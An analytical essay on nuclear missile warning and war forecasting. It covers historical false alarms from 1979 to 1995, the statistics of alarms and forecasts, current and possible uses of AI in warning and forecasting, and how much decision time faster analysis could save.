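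Confirming a warning with a second sensor takes time. According to Hart and Goldwater, radars would detect intercontinental missiles several minutes after the satellites did, out of a flight of about 30 minutes. A second sensor also guards much better against noise than against misinterpretation, because if the object is a real rocket on a harmless mission, both sensors will correctly report a rocket.

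During a crisis, an alarm from the same equipment is more likely to be real because an attack is more likely. Suppose that a week of threats has raised the prior probability of attack to 1 in 10,000 per check. In a million checks there are then about 100 attacks, of which the first sensor detects 99, and about ten false alarms. An alarm from that sensor alone now means about a 91 per cent chance of attack. This figure depends on the prior, however, and leaders rarely have a good way to tell 1 in 10,000 from 1 in 100,000. If the prior is 1 in 100,000, the same alarm means about a 50 per cent chance.

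A forecasting model could make this worse. Suppose a model estimates the risk of attack from many sources, including the infrared satellite. The satellite detects a bright flash, and the model raises its estimate from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 10,000. An officer takes the new figure as the prior, applies the satellite's alarm to it and arrives at 91 per cent. If the model raised its estimate only because of the flash, the officer has counted the flash twice, as fusion software can do with a duplicated report. The officer needs to use the estimate from before the flash as the prior, which still gives about 1 per cent.

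A 1 per cent chance of attack can justify some actions but not others. Acting makes sense if the chance of an attack times the harm from doing nothing exceeds the chance of no attack times the harm from acting unnecessarily. If losing the bombers on the ground would be a million times as bad as starting their engines unnecessarily, a 1 per cent chance easily justifies starting them. If a mistaken nuclear launch would be at least as bad as failing to answer a real attack, the chance of attack would have to exceed 50 per cent to justify launching, even by this crude calculation. Some precautions can also do harm that the calculation leaves out, because the other side may see them and react.

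### The computer errors of 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979 a test scenario got into the live system at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the joint US-Canadian warning headquarters in Colorado, and screens there showed a massive Soviet missile attack. The false attack also appeared at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, and in the Pentagon's command centre.

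*NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979) gave President Jimmy Carter the official explanation of the false alarm. Harold Brown, the defense secretary, wrote that NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the attack was false. But Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon also received warning data directly from some sensors, and within a minute their officers had noticed contradictions. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the satellites showed no launches and the radars had detected nothing, though both were working normally. A threat assessment conference dismissed the warning in less than six minutes.

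By then the military had reacted. Ten fighters had taken off, as had the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president. Accounts differ on how the nuclear forces responded. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and that nobody had raised the alert level of nuclear forces. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015) says that missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes. According to the headline of a later document release by the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified records, NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an "attack was underway", which is hard to reconcile with Brown's figure of six minutes. Brown wrote his memo within two weeks and had access to those involved, but he also used it to propose reassuring points for Congress, the press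 and allies.

The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) rejects newspaper claims that somebody caused the false alarm by loading the wrong tape, and reports that NORAD's commander later admitted that "the precise mode of failure" could not be replicated. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate test computer but did not get the money. After the false alarm, it got a $16 million test centre outside the mountain, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the GAO, the US Congress's audit office.

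The next major computer error came from the notification stage. According to Hart and Goldwater, at about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980 a display at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. The duty staff rang NORAD, which had no sign of a launch, but the controller sent the bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles. Some time later the Pentagon's screens showed submarine missiles as well.

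Officers concluded within minutes that the data were wrong because the direct feeds from the sensors showed nothing, the numbers did not develop as they would in any plausible attack, and the command posts were receiving different numbers that should have been identical. Even so, the Pacific command's airborne headquarters took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no threat, because the procedure was already under way.

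Investigators traced the fault to a chip costing 46 cents. NORAD tested its lines by continuously sending messages in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip randomly turned some of the zeros into 2s. On 6 June, NORAD ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault, which again produced false missiles and an order to start the bombers' engines. Brown later reported that NORAD had been unable to make the suspect chip fail again.

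The repairs were fairly simple. NORAD added an error-checking code, stopped using attack messages to test its lines and installed a display that let its staff see, for the first time, what it was sending to others. Strategic Air Command told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor feeds before alerting the bombers. Hart and Goldwater were satisfied that the United States had not come close to nuclear war, but they were less sure that the staff could have recognised a real attack preceded by stray data.

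The best-known story about false alarms comes from one of these nights, but it is not clear which. Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, was asleep when a military assistant, William Odom, rang at 3 a.m. to report 250 Soviet missiles, then rang again to report 2,200. A minute before Brzezinski meant to call the president, Odom rang a third time to say other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive's 2012 account places this in November 1979. Kimball (2019), an editorial from the Arms Control Association, places it on 3 June 1980, but a syndicated version, Global Issues' *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019), includes it in the 1979 alarm. The hour and the 2s in the missile counts fit June better, but the story also gives exercise tapes as the cause, which fits November.

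### Real objects with the wrong explanation

Two other alarms from those months began with real objects. On 3 October 1979 a radar on the US west coast detected an old rocket body about to fall out of orbit and reported it as a submarine-launched missile. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) reports that Odom took that call as well, at four in the morning, and wondered "how to use the remaining four or five minutes".

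Real Soviet missiles set off a warning in March 1980. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, told Brzezinski that sensors had detected launches from the Kuril Islands, which was not unusual. Early in a flight, the system can only project a "fan" of places where a missile might land, and one of these fans covered Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Strategic Air Command changed its readiness and the president's emergency aircraft began to roll. Five minutes into the conference call, further tracking showed that the missiles would land in Kamchatka, in the Soviet far east. The officers had needed to see more of the flight path. Confirmation by a second type of sensor could not have settled where the missiles would land, because it would only have shown that they existed, which nobody doubted.

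The evidence for the Soviet false alarm of 1983 is weaker because it comes mostly from later recollections. Shortly after midnight on 26 September, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command at Serpukhov-15, the bunker that monitored the Soviet warning satellites. According to *nuclear war false alarms* (2015), a popular account by Commonplace Facts, the alarm was for five US missiles, and Petrov had to report on it before anyone could confirm it. He reported a false alarm, reasoning that a US first strike would involve far more missiles. The usual explanation for the error is sunlight reflecting off high clouds. US-Soviet relations were extremely tense because a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier.

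In Bayesian terms, Petrov used evidence that was not built into the satellite's alarm. A report of five missiles was plausible as a technical fault and very implausible as the opening of a nuclear war. His judgement was good, but it would make a poor general rule. The same reasoning would have been dangerous in Colorado in 1979, when the screens showed the kind of massive attack that everyone expected, because it would have made the false alarm more believable. It could also lead an officer to dismiss a real attack that began with a few missiles aimed at command centres.

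The alarm of 25 January 1995 also lacks a published official record. Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket from northern Norway to study the aurora, and a Russian radar detected it. On radar, the rocket's early flight could resemble that of a US submarine missile. The radar worked properly, but Norway's notice of the launch, sent to Russia weeks in advance, was in another part of the government and had not reached the radar crew. President Boris Yeltsin said afterwards that the alarm had led to the first use of the briefcase through which Russian leaders would authorise a nuclear launch. Within minutes the Russians established that the rocket was not heading for Russia. Specialists still disagree about how dangerous the episode was.

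Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist whose work the National Security Archive summarises, argues that the calm outcomes of 1979 and 1980 were partly due to luck. Officers might have been more alarmed if real Soviet missile tests had coincided with the computer errors, or if relations had been worse. The staff did well, but they could also compare their screens with sensors that showed no launches. A test at the wrong moment would have made the sensors appear to confirm the false display, and worse relations would have made an attack seem more likely even before the warning.

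### AI in nuclear warning

How much AI is already in nuclear command, control and communications depends partly on what counts as AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) reports on a workshop where 30 government and outside specialists said these systems already used AI, mainly in early warning and signals processing. The report describes "classic AI", which follows human-written rules, as a tool for combining data from several command centres. It describes the United States as "likely exploring" machine learning, and could not establish whether anyone was considering generative models, such as those that write text.

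A few months later, Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, found no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into these systems. Shanahan is a retired US Air Force lieutenant general. The two statements appear to conflict, most likely because Shanahan was thinking of newer systems that learn, while the workshop was also counting older software.

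Official plans are firmer evidence, though they contain little detail. In March 2025, General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, told the Senate that the command "will use" AI and machine learning "to enable and accelerate human decision-making", and promised to keep a human in the loop (quoted in Hays 2026, *On the Precipice*). His statement does not establish that a machine-learning model now classifies missile launches.

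Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, expect AI to reduce false positives, confirm threats faster and distinguish warheads from decoys by combining sensor data. They infer this from official priorities and research, and consider it highly likely that the integration of advanced AI has begun. Part of their evidence is that OpenAI and Anthropic work with US nuclear laboratories. This seems to be weak evidence about missile warning, because those laboratories design and maintain weapons and do not run the warning network.

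AI used outside nuclear systems may also affect nuclear decisions. Shanahan gives the example of computer vision from Project Maven, which could influence an intelligence assessment that later reaches nuclear planners, who might not know that AI was involved. In the worked example, an officer's prior could already include the flash detected by the satellite for this reason.

Past false alarms suggest where AI could help. A model trained on many examples of sunlight on clouds might have given the 1983 signal a low score. Better tracking software might have narrowed the March 1980 threat fan sooner. In 1995, a program that searched launch notices could have found the Norwegian letter if it had been connected to the foreign ministry's files. The June 1980 fault required only an ordinary error-checking code.

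The 1979 alarm is a harder case because NORAD's processed data showed a consistent and realistic attack, and software that received only that data would have had nothing to contradict it. Software that compared NORAD's display with the raw sensor data could have reported the contradiction in a second, but officers found it in about a minute anyway. They caught both computer errors because they received information by two routes and the two versions disagreed. A single merged picture like Maven's could remove that check, even if it was more accurate on most days. Keeping a separate view of the raw sensor data would be an inexpensive way to preserve it.

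A better detector would not necessarily make decisions safer. Commanders could use it to reduce false alarms without missing more launches, or they could lower the detection threshold to catch more launches and accept as many false alarms as before. Even if false alarms became rarer, leaders might act faster on an alarm if told that alarms were now reliable.

### Too few attacks to learn from

Tests and space launches regularly supply real examples of missile launches, and wars supply many more, so a model can learn what a launch looks like. Hayes cites six to 20 missiles on a quiet shift at the US satellite control base, and hundreds in a day during recent wars. But no state has ever fired nuclear missiles at another, so a model has no real examples of such an attack to learn from. Machine learning should therefore help more with detecting launches than with deciding whether a launch is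 the start of a nuclear war.

Developers can fill the gap with simulated attacks, but a model trained on these learns what its designers think an attack would look like. Such a model might well have given a high score to the 1979 test scenario, which was also based on what people imagined a Soviet attack would look like. An enemy planning a real attack would have good reason to make it look like something else. Participants in the 2025 workshop considered AI riskiest where the stakes were high and data about real events scarce, yet they counted early warning among the "low-stakes" uses. That label is hard to defend for software that determines which signals officers see as missiles, though it may be fair for software that only reformats sensor data.

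The shortage also makes such a model hard to test. As a rule of thumb, if something has not happened in *n* independent trials, one can be 95 per cent confident that its probability is below 3/*n*. To show that a system's false-alarm probability is below 1 in 100,000, its developers would need about 300,000 checks made when there was no attack, all without a false alarm. At one check every ten minutes, that is less than six years of data, and they could use old recordings. To show with the same confidence that the system misses fewer than 1 per cent of nuclear attacks, they would need to test it on about 300 real attacks and detect them all.

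## Forecasting an attack days or weeks ahead

Wars between states are rare, and the evidence available before one is usually also consistent with peace, as with the launchers outside their garages in the imagined crisis. A forecaster has to choose which signs to collect, which past cases to compare them with, how to turn them into a probability of attack within a stated period, and how high that probability must be before someone tells the commander.

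### From recent deaths to an alarm

The simplest forecasting tool is an indicator list, on which analysts tick off steps that an enemy would take before attacking. Someone has to decide how much weight to give each step, unless a statistical model estimates the weights from past cases.

In *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, Nemkova (2026) trained a model small enough to follow from start to finish. It estimates whether deaths from armed conflict in a country will exceed 130 per cent of their recent level over the next 30 days. Its inputs are eleven numbers about the preceding weeks, and none of them identifies the country. Eight describe the violence, including total deaths, deaths in the deadliest single event, and the ratio of deaths in the last 14 days to deaths in the 14 days before. The other three record whether the trend is stable, rising or falling.

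The method, logistic regression, first converts each number to its distance from the average of past cases, measured in standard deviations. It then multiplies each result by a weight, chosen to fit the past cases as well as possible, and adds up the products. Finally, it converts the sum *s* to a value between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)). In an invented example, 45 people died in the last fortnight and 15 in the fortnight before, a ratio of 3. If the average ratio is 1.5 with a standard deviation of 1, the rescaled value is 1.5, and a weight of 0.6 turns it into 0.9. If the other terms add up to −0.1, the sum is 0.8 and the output is 0.69.

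The 69 per cent figure overstates the chance of escalation, and an officer could easily misread it. Only 178 of the 968 training cases were escalations, and Nemkova gave them extra weight so that both outcomes counted equally. This multiplies the odds of escalation by about 4.4 (790/178). Correcting for it lowers the chance to about 33 per cent. With the same correction, an alarm set at 0.5 goes off whenever the chance exceeds about 18 per cent.

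Counting correct answers would be a poor way to score such a model. In the test, 80 per cent of cases were not escalations, so a program that never warned anyone would be right 80 per cent of the time. Nemkova used the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of alarms that prove right) with recall (the share of escalations that the model catches):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

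On a scale from 0 to 1, the logistic regression scored 0.402 on 660 later cases, compared with 0.333 for a rule that always predicts escalation. The published rates imply that the regression raised 256 alarms, of which 78 were correct, and missed 54 escalations. It did better than guessing, but about seven in ten of its alarms were false.

### Old wars and new ones

Predicting more violence in a country already at war is much easier than predicting a new war. The Violence Early Warning System (VIEWS), an academic project, forecasts monthly deaths in conflicts involving a state. It covers whole countries and, in Africa and the Middle East, grid squares about 55 kilometres wide. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024) reports that in the project's earlier competition, most models did worse on common measures than a basic model that always predicted no change.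 Even sophisticated machine learning models tended to miss outbreaks in places that had been peaceful.

Eighty-seven per cent of the monthly country records show no deaths, as do 99 per cent of those for grid squares, so a forecast of no deaths is usually right. Forecasts of average deaths hide small risks of very deadly months, because a 60 per cent chance of two deaths and a 1 per cent chance of 120 deaths both average 1.2.

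The organisers of the next VIEWS competition therefore wanted full probability distributions, and received 24 entries from 13 teams. Their main measure is the continuous ranked probability score:

CRPS = ∫ [*F*(*x*) − **1**(*x* ≥ *y*)]² d*x*

Here *F*(*x*) is the forecast probability of at most *x* deaths, *y* is the number of deaths that occurred, and **1**(*x* ≥ *y*) is 1 when *x* is at least *y* and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better.

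Suppose a new war would kill 1,000 people in its first month, and a model correctly puts the chance of war at 1 per cent. It scores 0.1 if peace holds (0.01² × 1,000) and about 980 if war comes (0.99² × 1,000), an average of 9.9. A model that always predicts zero deaths scores 0 if peace holds and 1,000 if war comes, an average of 10. The first model's average is only 1 per cent better, so it would take a very long record to tell the two apart.

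Other systems have similar limits. ACLED (2024) maintains the database of political violence that Nemkova used and forecasts up to six months ahead. It predicted 12,348 violent events worldwide for July 2024. Such a total could be almost exactly right even in a month when a new war began, because existing wars account for most of the events. The main test in *What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?* (2026) covers Sudan, Ethiopia, Somalia, Myanmar and Ukraine, which were all already at war, so a high score would be weak evidence that a model can predict surprise attacks. For conflicts between states, *What can we Learn from Predictive Modeling?* (2016) cites a study from 2000 in which a neural network predicted 17 per cent of conflicts and a conventional logistic regression predicted none.

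### Language models and general forecasting skill

Language models can use evidence that death counts leave out, such as speeches and diplomatic reports. Nemkova tested whether two older models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, could predict escalation from only a country's name and the period. Llama predicted escalation in all 210 cases from countries whose violence gets little English-language coverage. GPT-4o predicted none in the 120 cases from the most heavily covered countries, so it missed all five escalations there, including Israel's in October 2023. Adding recent event counts made both models worse overall. They seem to have relied on each country's reputation, which is a serious fault in a system meant to detect change.

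In *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) gave newer models 158 news articles from before the US and Israeli attack on Iran. Asked about the situation on 27 February, the eve of the attack, the models mostly described the US build-up as preparation for war. When asked whether Washington might prefer sanctions and diplomacy, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash gave considerable weight to reports of progress at talks in Geneva. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave those reports less weight, on the grounds that the deployment had "created its own momentum".

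Claude was right, but this was a single crisis that ended in war, so a model that predicted war in every crisis would have done just as well. One of the three questions for that day also mentioned "the announcement of Operation Epic Fury", which largely revealed the answer.

AI systems now answer general forecasting questions about as well as the best people. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared ten professional forecasters from Metaculus, a forecasting platform, with the ten best bots. The score for a yes-or-no question is 100 × ln(*b*/*h*), where *b* and *h* are the probabilities that the bot team and the human team gave to the outcome that occurred. If the humans gave that outcome 60 per cent and the bots gave it 50, the bots would score −18. The humans led by an average of 0.26 points per question, equivalent to giving the outcome 60 per cent instead of 59.8, and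 the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.935). They had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still outscored every individual bot.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* came to a similar conclusion in July 2026 about superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes this in *Not So Fast*. It says it has not found language models to be as good as superforecasters in its client work, though its sample is small. It also argues that an AI anchored to market prices will overreact whenever the market does.

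Even if the bots fully matched the professionals, that would not show that a model can detect a secret decision to attack. Typical Metaculus questions from early 2026 were about how many vehicles Tesla would deliver and how warm March would be, and nobody was trying to mislead the forecasters. Average scores are also a poor measure of how well forecasters predict rare disasters. If the bots gave 1 per cent to an invasion that then happened, and the professionals gave 10 per cent, the bots would lose 230 points. Over 100 questions, this miss would move the average by 2.3 points, about nine times the summer's gap.

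### RYaN's indicators and its computer

The Soviet Union tried to forecast a surprise nuclear attack with a very large list of indicators. In May 1981 the KGB, its main intelligence service, launched Project RYaN, named from the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack". The Wilson Center's *Crying Wolf?* calls it the biggest peacetime intelligence operation in Soviet history. The project was driven by fear of a strike that would destroy the Soviet leadership before it could respond. That fear grew as the United States prepared to put Pershing II missiles in West Germany, less than ten minutes' flight from Soviet soil.

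Much of the detail comes from East German files, as Schaefer, Jones and Fischer show in *Forecasting Nuclear War*. In February 1983, Moscow sent its London station 20 tasks, including checking blood bank stocks and watching evacuation sites, nuclear decision-makers and the heads of churches and banks. By the mid-1980s, a catalogue listed 292 indicators covering politics, the military, intelligence services, civil defence and the economy, including one about the White House parking lot. East Germany's foreign intelligence service reported in 1986 that it covered 226 of the indicators "to varying degree".

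Some of the indicators were sensible. For example, the watchers had identified the two presidential aircraft equipped for use in a nuclear war. Others, such as the mass slaughter of cattle, reflected how the Soviet bloc itself would have prepared for war. Fischer, a retired CIA officer, thinks the whole approach was better suited to the age before nuclear weapons, when armies needed time to mobilise. A third of US strategic nuclear forces were on permanent alert and could have attacked without most of these preparations.

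The KGB and its East German partners apparently never ranked or weighted the indicators. The files also contain no threshold for how many positive signs should lead officers to conclude that an attack was coming. A long list without such a rule produces many coincidences. If each of 226 indicators had a 5 per cent chance of looking abnormal in a quiet month, about 11 would look abnormal on average.

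RYaN included a Soviet computer model with 40,000 weighted military, political and economic factors, according to a 1990 report by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board that Jones, Blanton and Harper present in *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (2015). The model's best-known output was an estimate that Soviet power would fall to 45 per cent of US power by 1984. This was not a probability of attack, though it may have frightened people who thought a stronger America would attack. Popular accounts nonetheless often describe RYaN as a computer that predicted war. The East German files mention software problems that nobody seems to have solved.

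According to Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who spied for Britain, stations had to send in alarming information even when their officers didn't believe it, and Moscow then became alarmed by the reports and demanded more. The number of reports therefore partly reflected Moscow's demand for them, much as sightings at a missile base rise when more satellites pass over it. Vadim Bakatin, the last KGB chairman, instead remembered regular reports stating that a given country was not about to drop nuclear bombs on the Soviet Union. Both accounts could be true. The monthly summaries continued until April 1989, by which time the superpowers were dismantling missiles.

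### How close Able Archer 83 came to war

In November 1983, NATO staff rehearsed the move from conventional to nuclear war in a command-post exercise called Able Archer 83. They practised a new procedure for releasing nuclear weapons, and some US aircraft taxied out of their hangars with realistic dummy warheads. In the series of exercises that led up to it, 19,000 US soldiers had flown to Europe under radio silence.

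The Soviet reaction was unusual. The advisory board counted more than 36 intelligence flights and found that Warsaw Pact forces had suspended all other flights from 4 to 10 November, probably to keep aircraft available for combat. Helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them. Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, the US Air Force's intelligence chief in Europe, saw signs of a higher Soviet alert and advised against raising the West's alert level. The board, which drew on hundreds of documents and more than 75 interviews, concluded that the United States might have unintentionally put relations "on a hair trigger". *The Soviet Side of the 1983 War Scare*, published by History News Network, describes Soviet documents confirming that some senior intelligence officials, military officers and Politburo members feared a first strike under cover of NATO's exercises.

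Miles (2021), in *The Mythical War Scare of 1983*, rejects the idea that war was close. East Germany's defence minister told the country's leader that the exercise would unfold as in previous years, and an East German military report said its nuclear phase did not reflect NATO's real view of the world situation. Several Soviet generals later denied that anyone had expected an attack. One said Soviet officers monitored NATO's nuclear release communications every hour and believed they would recognise a real order. Miles also plays down RYaN's importance. A month before the exercise, a KGB deputy chairman told the East Germans that the project was still with a research institute and that the main decisions "have yet to be taken".

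The same alert can support opposite conclusions about whether a government expects an attack. A 1984 US intelligence estimate argued that Moscow could not have expected one, since it had raised the readiness of only selected air units. The board later called that estimate overconfident. A government that feared an attack might also choose a partial alert to avoid provoking the other side.

Both bodies of evidence have weaknesses. The board saw secret intercepts but had to infer Soviet thinking from Soviet behaviour. The generals spoke years later and may have wanted to appear calm. The East German papers date from the time, but they show what people thought in East Berlin, not Moscow, and no RYaN report from that November has become public. On balance, the fear seems to have been real in parts of the Soviet system, and so were the military precautions, but there is no good evidence that the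 leadership was about to order a strike. A CIA study described the KGB's assessment as "more of a storm warning than a hurricane alert". Anyone training a model on past crises must label this one as either a near-war or a noisy exercise, and historians still disagree about which it was after four decades.

### Raven Sentry's 70 per cent

Insurgent attacks are more promising for machine learning because there are so many of them. In 2019, US intelligence officers in Afghanistan began work on Raven Sentry, a model that warned of attacks on district and provincial centres. US troops were leaving, so there were fewer people and sensors to collect information. The model used unclassified material such as news, social media, commercial satellite images and weather data, together with records of past attacks. It used patterns that had little to do with anyone's stated intentions. For example, attacks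 were more likely when the temperature was above 4°C, there was little moonlight and it wasn't raining. Some attacks took place at the same sites and times of year as attacks on Soviet forces in the 1980s.

The Economist reported in 2024 that Raven Sentry had reached 70 per cent accuracy by October 2020, meaning that when it rated an attack 80 to 90 per cent likely, its highest rating, an attack followed 70 per cent of the time. Colonel Thomas Spahr of the US Army War College, who described the project in the journal *Parameters*, judged that the model performed about as well as human analysts but much faster.

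In Nemkova's terms, this 70 per cent is precision, and only for the strongest warnings. It does not measure the share of all attacks that the model predicted. A system that issued ten such warnings and got seven right would score 70 per cent even if it missed a hundred other attacks. The result also suggests poor calibration, with stated probabilities at least ten points too high.

The number of warnings matters too. Seven hits out of ten would be compatible with a true rate of about 35 to 93 per cent, while 70 out of 100 would narrow the range to about 60 to 79 per cent. A fair test would also compare the hit rate with the base rate. If half of the threatened districts suffered an attack in an ordinary week, 70 per cent would be a modest improvement, but if only one in twenty did, it would be impressive. The project ended with the US withdrawal in August 2021, before its record was long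 enough to settle these questions.

### Ukraine before February 2022

Russia's build-up around Ukraine was easy to see. Newspapers published commercial satellite images of its camps, and in early December 2021 US officials said Russia was planning an offensive with up to 175,000 troops. But governments looking at much the same forces disagreed about their purpose. The United States and Britain thought an invasion was likely. France's military chief, Thierry Burkhard, said afterwards that French intelligence had thought conquering Ukraine would be too costly and that Russia had other options. President Volodymyr Zelensky of Ukraine complained in January 2022 about talk of imminent war.

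There were decent reasons for doubt. In the spring of 2021, Russia massed about 100,000 troops near Ukraine and then announced their withdrawal. A large force is also useful for extracting concessions, so its presence is about as likely under a bluff as under a planned invasion. Less visible preparations are more informative. In late January 2022, US officials reported that Russia was moving blood supplies towards the front, which would have interested RYaN's watchers, but Ukraine's deputy defence minister denied the report. If such a movement were three times as likely before an invasion as during a bluff, confirming it would raise even odds of an invasion to 3 to 1.

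The sceptics were right that an invasion would be extremely damaging to Russia, but they wrongly assumed that Vladimir Putin saw it the same way. The US government also had secret sources, and on 18 February President Joe Biden said he was convinced Putin had decided to invade. The invasion began six days later. US officials were right about the attack but wrongly expected Kyiv to fall within days.

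A model like Nemkova's would probably have helped little here, because the fighting in eastern Ukraine had killed few people in 2021. Raven Sentry's method does not transfer easily either. Hundreds of local commanders attacking in similar conditions leave a pattern, but Putin had never before ordered a full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and there were no similar cases from which to learn how much weight to give each sign. In December, US officials said they did not know whether he had decided. A leader may order preparations for an attack to keep the option open, then choose in the final days for reasons that do not appear in any earlier data. CSET concludes that traditional intelligence methods can be more valuable where records of war are so scarce, because they draw on a richer understanding of the context.

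### When a warning prevents the attack

Washington published its warnings partly to deter Russia. If Putin had then decided not to invade, many people would have concluded that the Americans had been wrong.

The same problem can distort a model's measured accuracy. Suppose that Raven Sentry issued 100 warnings and that, without any response, an attack would have followed 80 of them. Commanders reinforce the district after half of the warnings, and reinforcement deters half of the attacks there. Forty attacks take place in the districts without reinforcements and 20 in the others. The model's measured accuracy is then 60 per cent, although 80 per cent of its warnings were correct. If the developers retrain it on these results without recording the reinforcements, it will underestimate the likelihood of an attack when the same signs appear again.

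A better method is to forecast both what will happen if nobody responds and what will happen if the commander acts, then record whether the commander acted. Where local attacks are frequent, analysts could also compare warnings that led to action with similar warnings that did not, but no government could run that experiment with an invasion of its own territory.

In the spring of 1973, Israel saw signs that Egypt was preparing for war. The Israeli army raised its readiness and called up some reservists, although military intelligence thought war unlikely. No attack came, and it is still hard to tell whether these measures affected Egypt's plans. At the time, military intelligence appeared to have been right and the precautions a waste of money. Its head, Eli Zeira, had more credibility when he again rated war as unlikely that autumn. Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October.

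## How faster analysis changes the time left to decide

A warning helps only if the leader who receives it still has time to act. Counting from the start of an attack, or of the preparations for one, decision time *D* is:

*D* = *L* − (*s* + *c* + *b* + *t*)

*L* is the last moment at which forces can receive an order and still carry it out in time. The other terms are the times needed for sensing (*s*), confirmation (*c*), briefing (*b*) and transmission of the order (*t*). In the imagined crisis, *L* was 300 minutes and the first three steps took 240, which left the leader 60 minutes to decide, ignoring transmission time.

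The formula assumes that each step ends before the next begins. If officers wake the president while radars are still searching for the missiles, the president gains time but starts deliberating on incomplete evidence.

### Minutes for missiles, days for armies

In *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process*, Blair (2019) estimated how long each step would take after Russia launched intercontinental missiles at the United States. In this timetable, an infrared satellite detects the missiles after one minute, and by the fourth minute warning teams must say how confident they are that the threat is real. Officers then contact the president and any advisers they can reach, and the head of Strategic Command finishes a short briefing at minute ten. The president has until about minute 17 to choose a response. Proving the president's identity and sending the order take three more minutes. Missile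 crews need two minutes to authenticate the order and prepare, and the missiles leave their silos over the next five, ending at minute 27, when the first Russian warheads could explode.

The table applies the formula to this attack and to two other cases. The flight time for the submarine missile comes from the US Congressional Research Service, which estimates that missiles fired from closer to US shores might arrive in about 15 minutes, compared with about 30 for missiles from Russia. The rest of that column reuses Blair's estimates.

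| | Intercontinental missile (minutes, all estimates) | Submarine missile (minutes, all estimates) | Build-up on a border (days, all invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack arrives | 27 | 15 | 20 |
| Forces carry out the order | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Last useful order (*L*) | 20 | 8 | 13 |
| Sensing (*s*) | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Confirmation (*c*) | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Briefing (*b*) | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| Transmission (*t*) | 3 | 3 | 1 |
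| Decision time (*D*) | 7 | −5 | 5 |

Seven minutes fits the Congressional Research Service's figure of less than ten. Lewis's *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?* gives the president two or three minutes at best. That is closer to the seven-minute estimate than it looks, because Blair expects ground radars to confirm the attack between minutes 10 and 15, while the president is already deliberating. A president who waited until minute 15 for the radars would have two minutes left. Some published figures are higher because they include more steps. The maximum of 18 to 28 minutes given by NTI, a US organisation that works to reduce nuclear risks, also covers warning and briefing.

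The negative result for the submarine missile means that the United States could not launch its land-based missiles before the first warhead landed. Even if the briefing took no time, the president would have only one minute. Such an attack may threaten bombers before it threatens silos. Gronlund and Wright (1992) calculated in *Depressed trajectory SLBMs* that submarine missiles on unusually low trajectories could hit bomber bases up to about 2,000 kilometres away in roughly the time bombers need to escape. Hitting hardened targets such as silos that way would require a manoeuvring warhead. The CIA's *Depressed Trajectories* (1982) had judged that Soviet submarines were unlikely to use such trajectories. Bombers also have more time than the table suggests, because a controller can send crews to their aircraft without waiting for the president, as happened in June 1980.

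Faster analysis helps much more in some of these cases than in others. In the build-up, images might sit unopened for most of the four days of sensing. Software that examined every image on arrival could cut the sensing time to a few hours and raise decision time from five days to almost nine. In the intercontinental attack, a program that classified the launch instantly and perfectly would save at most the three minutes of confirmation, giving the president ten minutes instead of seven. It could not make the missiles' heat visible or bring the missiles within radar range any sooner.

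US policy may rule out part of that saving. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the United States committed in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep people involved in every step that is "critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions on using nuclear weapons. That seems to include judging whether a launch is real. Air Force and Space Force officials also hope AI will help transmit orders faster, according to The War Zone's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal*. By Blair's estimates, AI could save at most three minutes at that stage, and part of that time is spent confirming that the person giving the order is the president.

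### What people do with the time they save

When analysis is faster, people can use the time saved to think, act earlier or make another decision. The US Air Force has tested AI planning tools in a series of short experiments called DASH, and the results show why people need to spend some of that time checking the tools' work. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reported that in the second experiment human staff wrote three attack plans in about 16 minutes, while AI tools wrote ten in roughly eight seconds. Major General Robert Claude said the AI plans were not all viable. The errors were subtle, such as failing to pick the right sensor for the weather. If a specialist needs two minutes to check each plan, checking all ten takes 20 minutes, longer than the staff took to write three.

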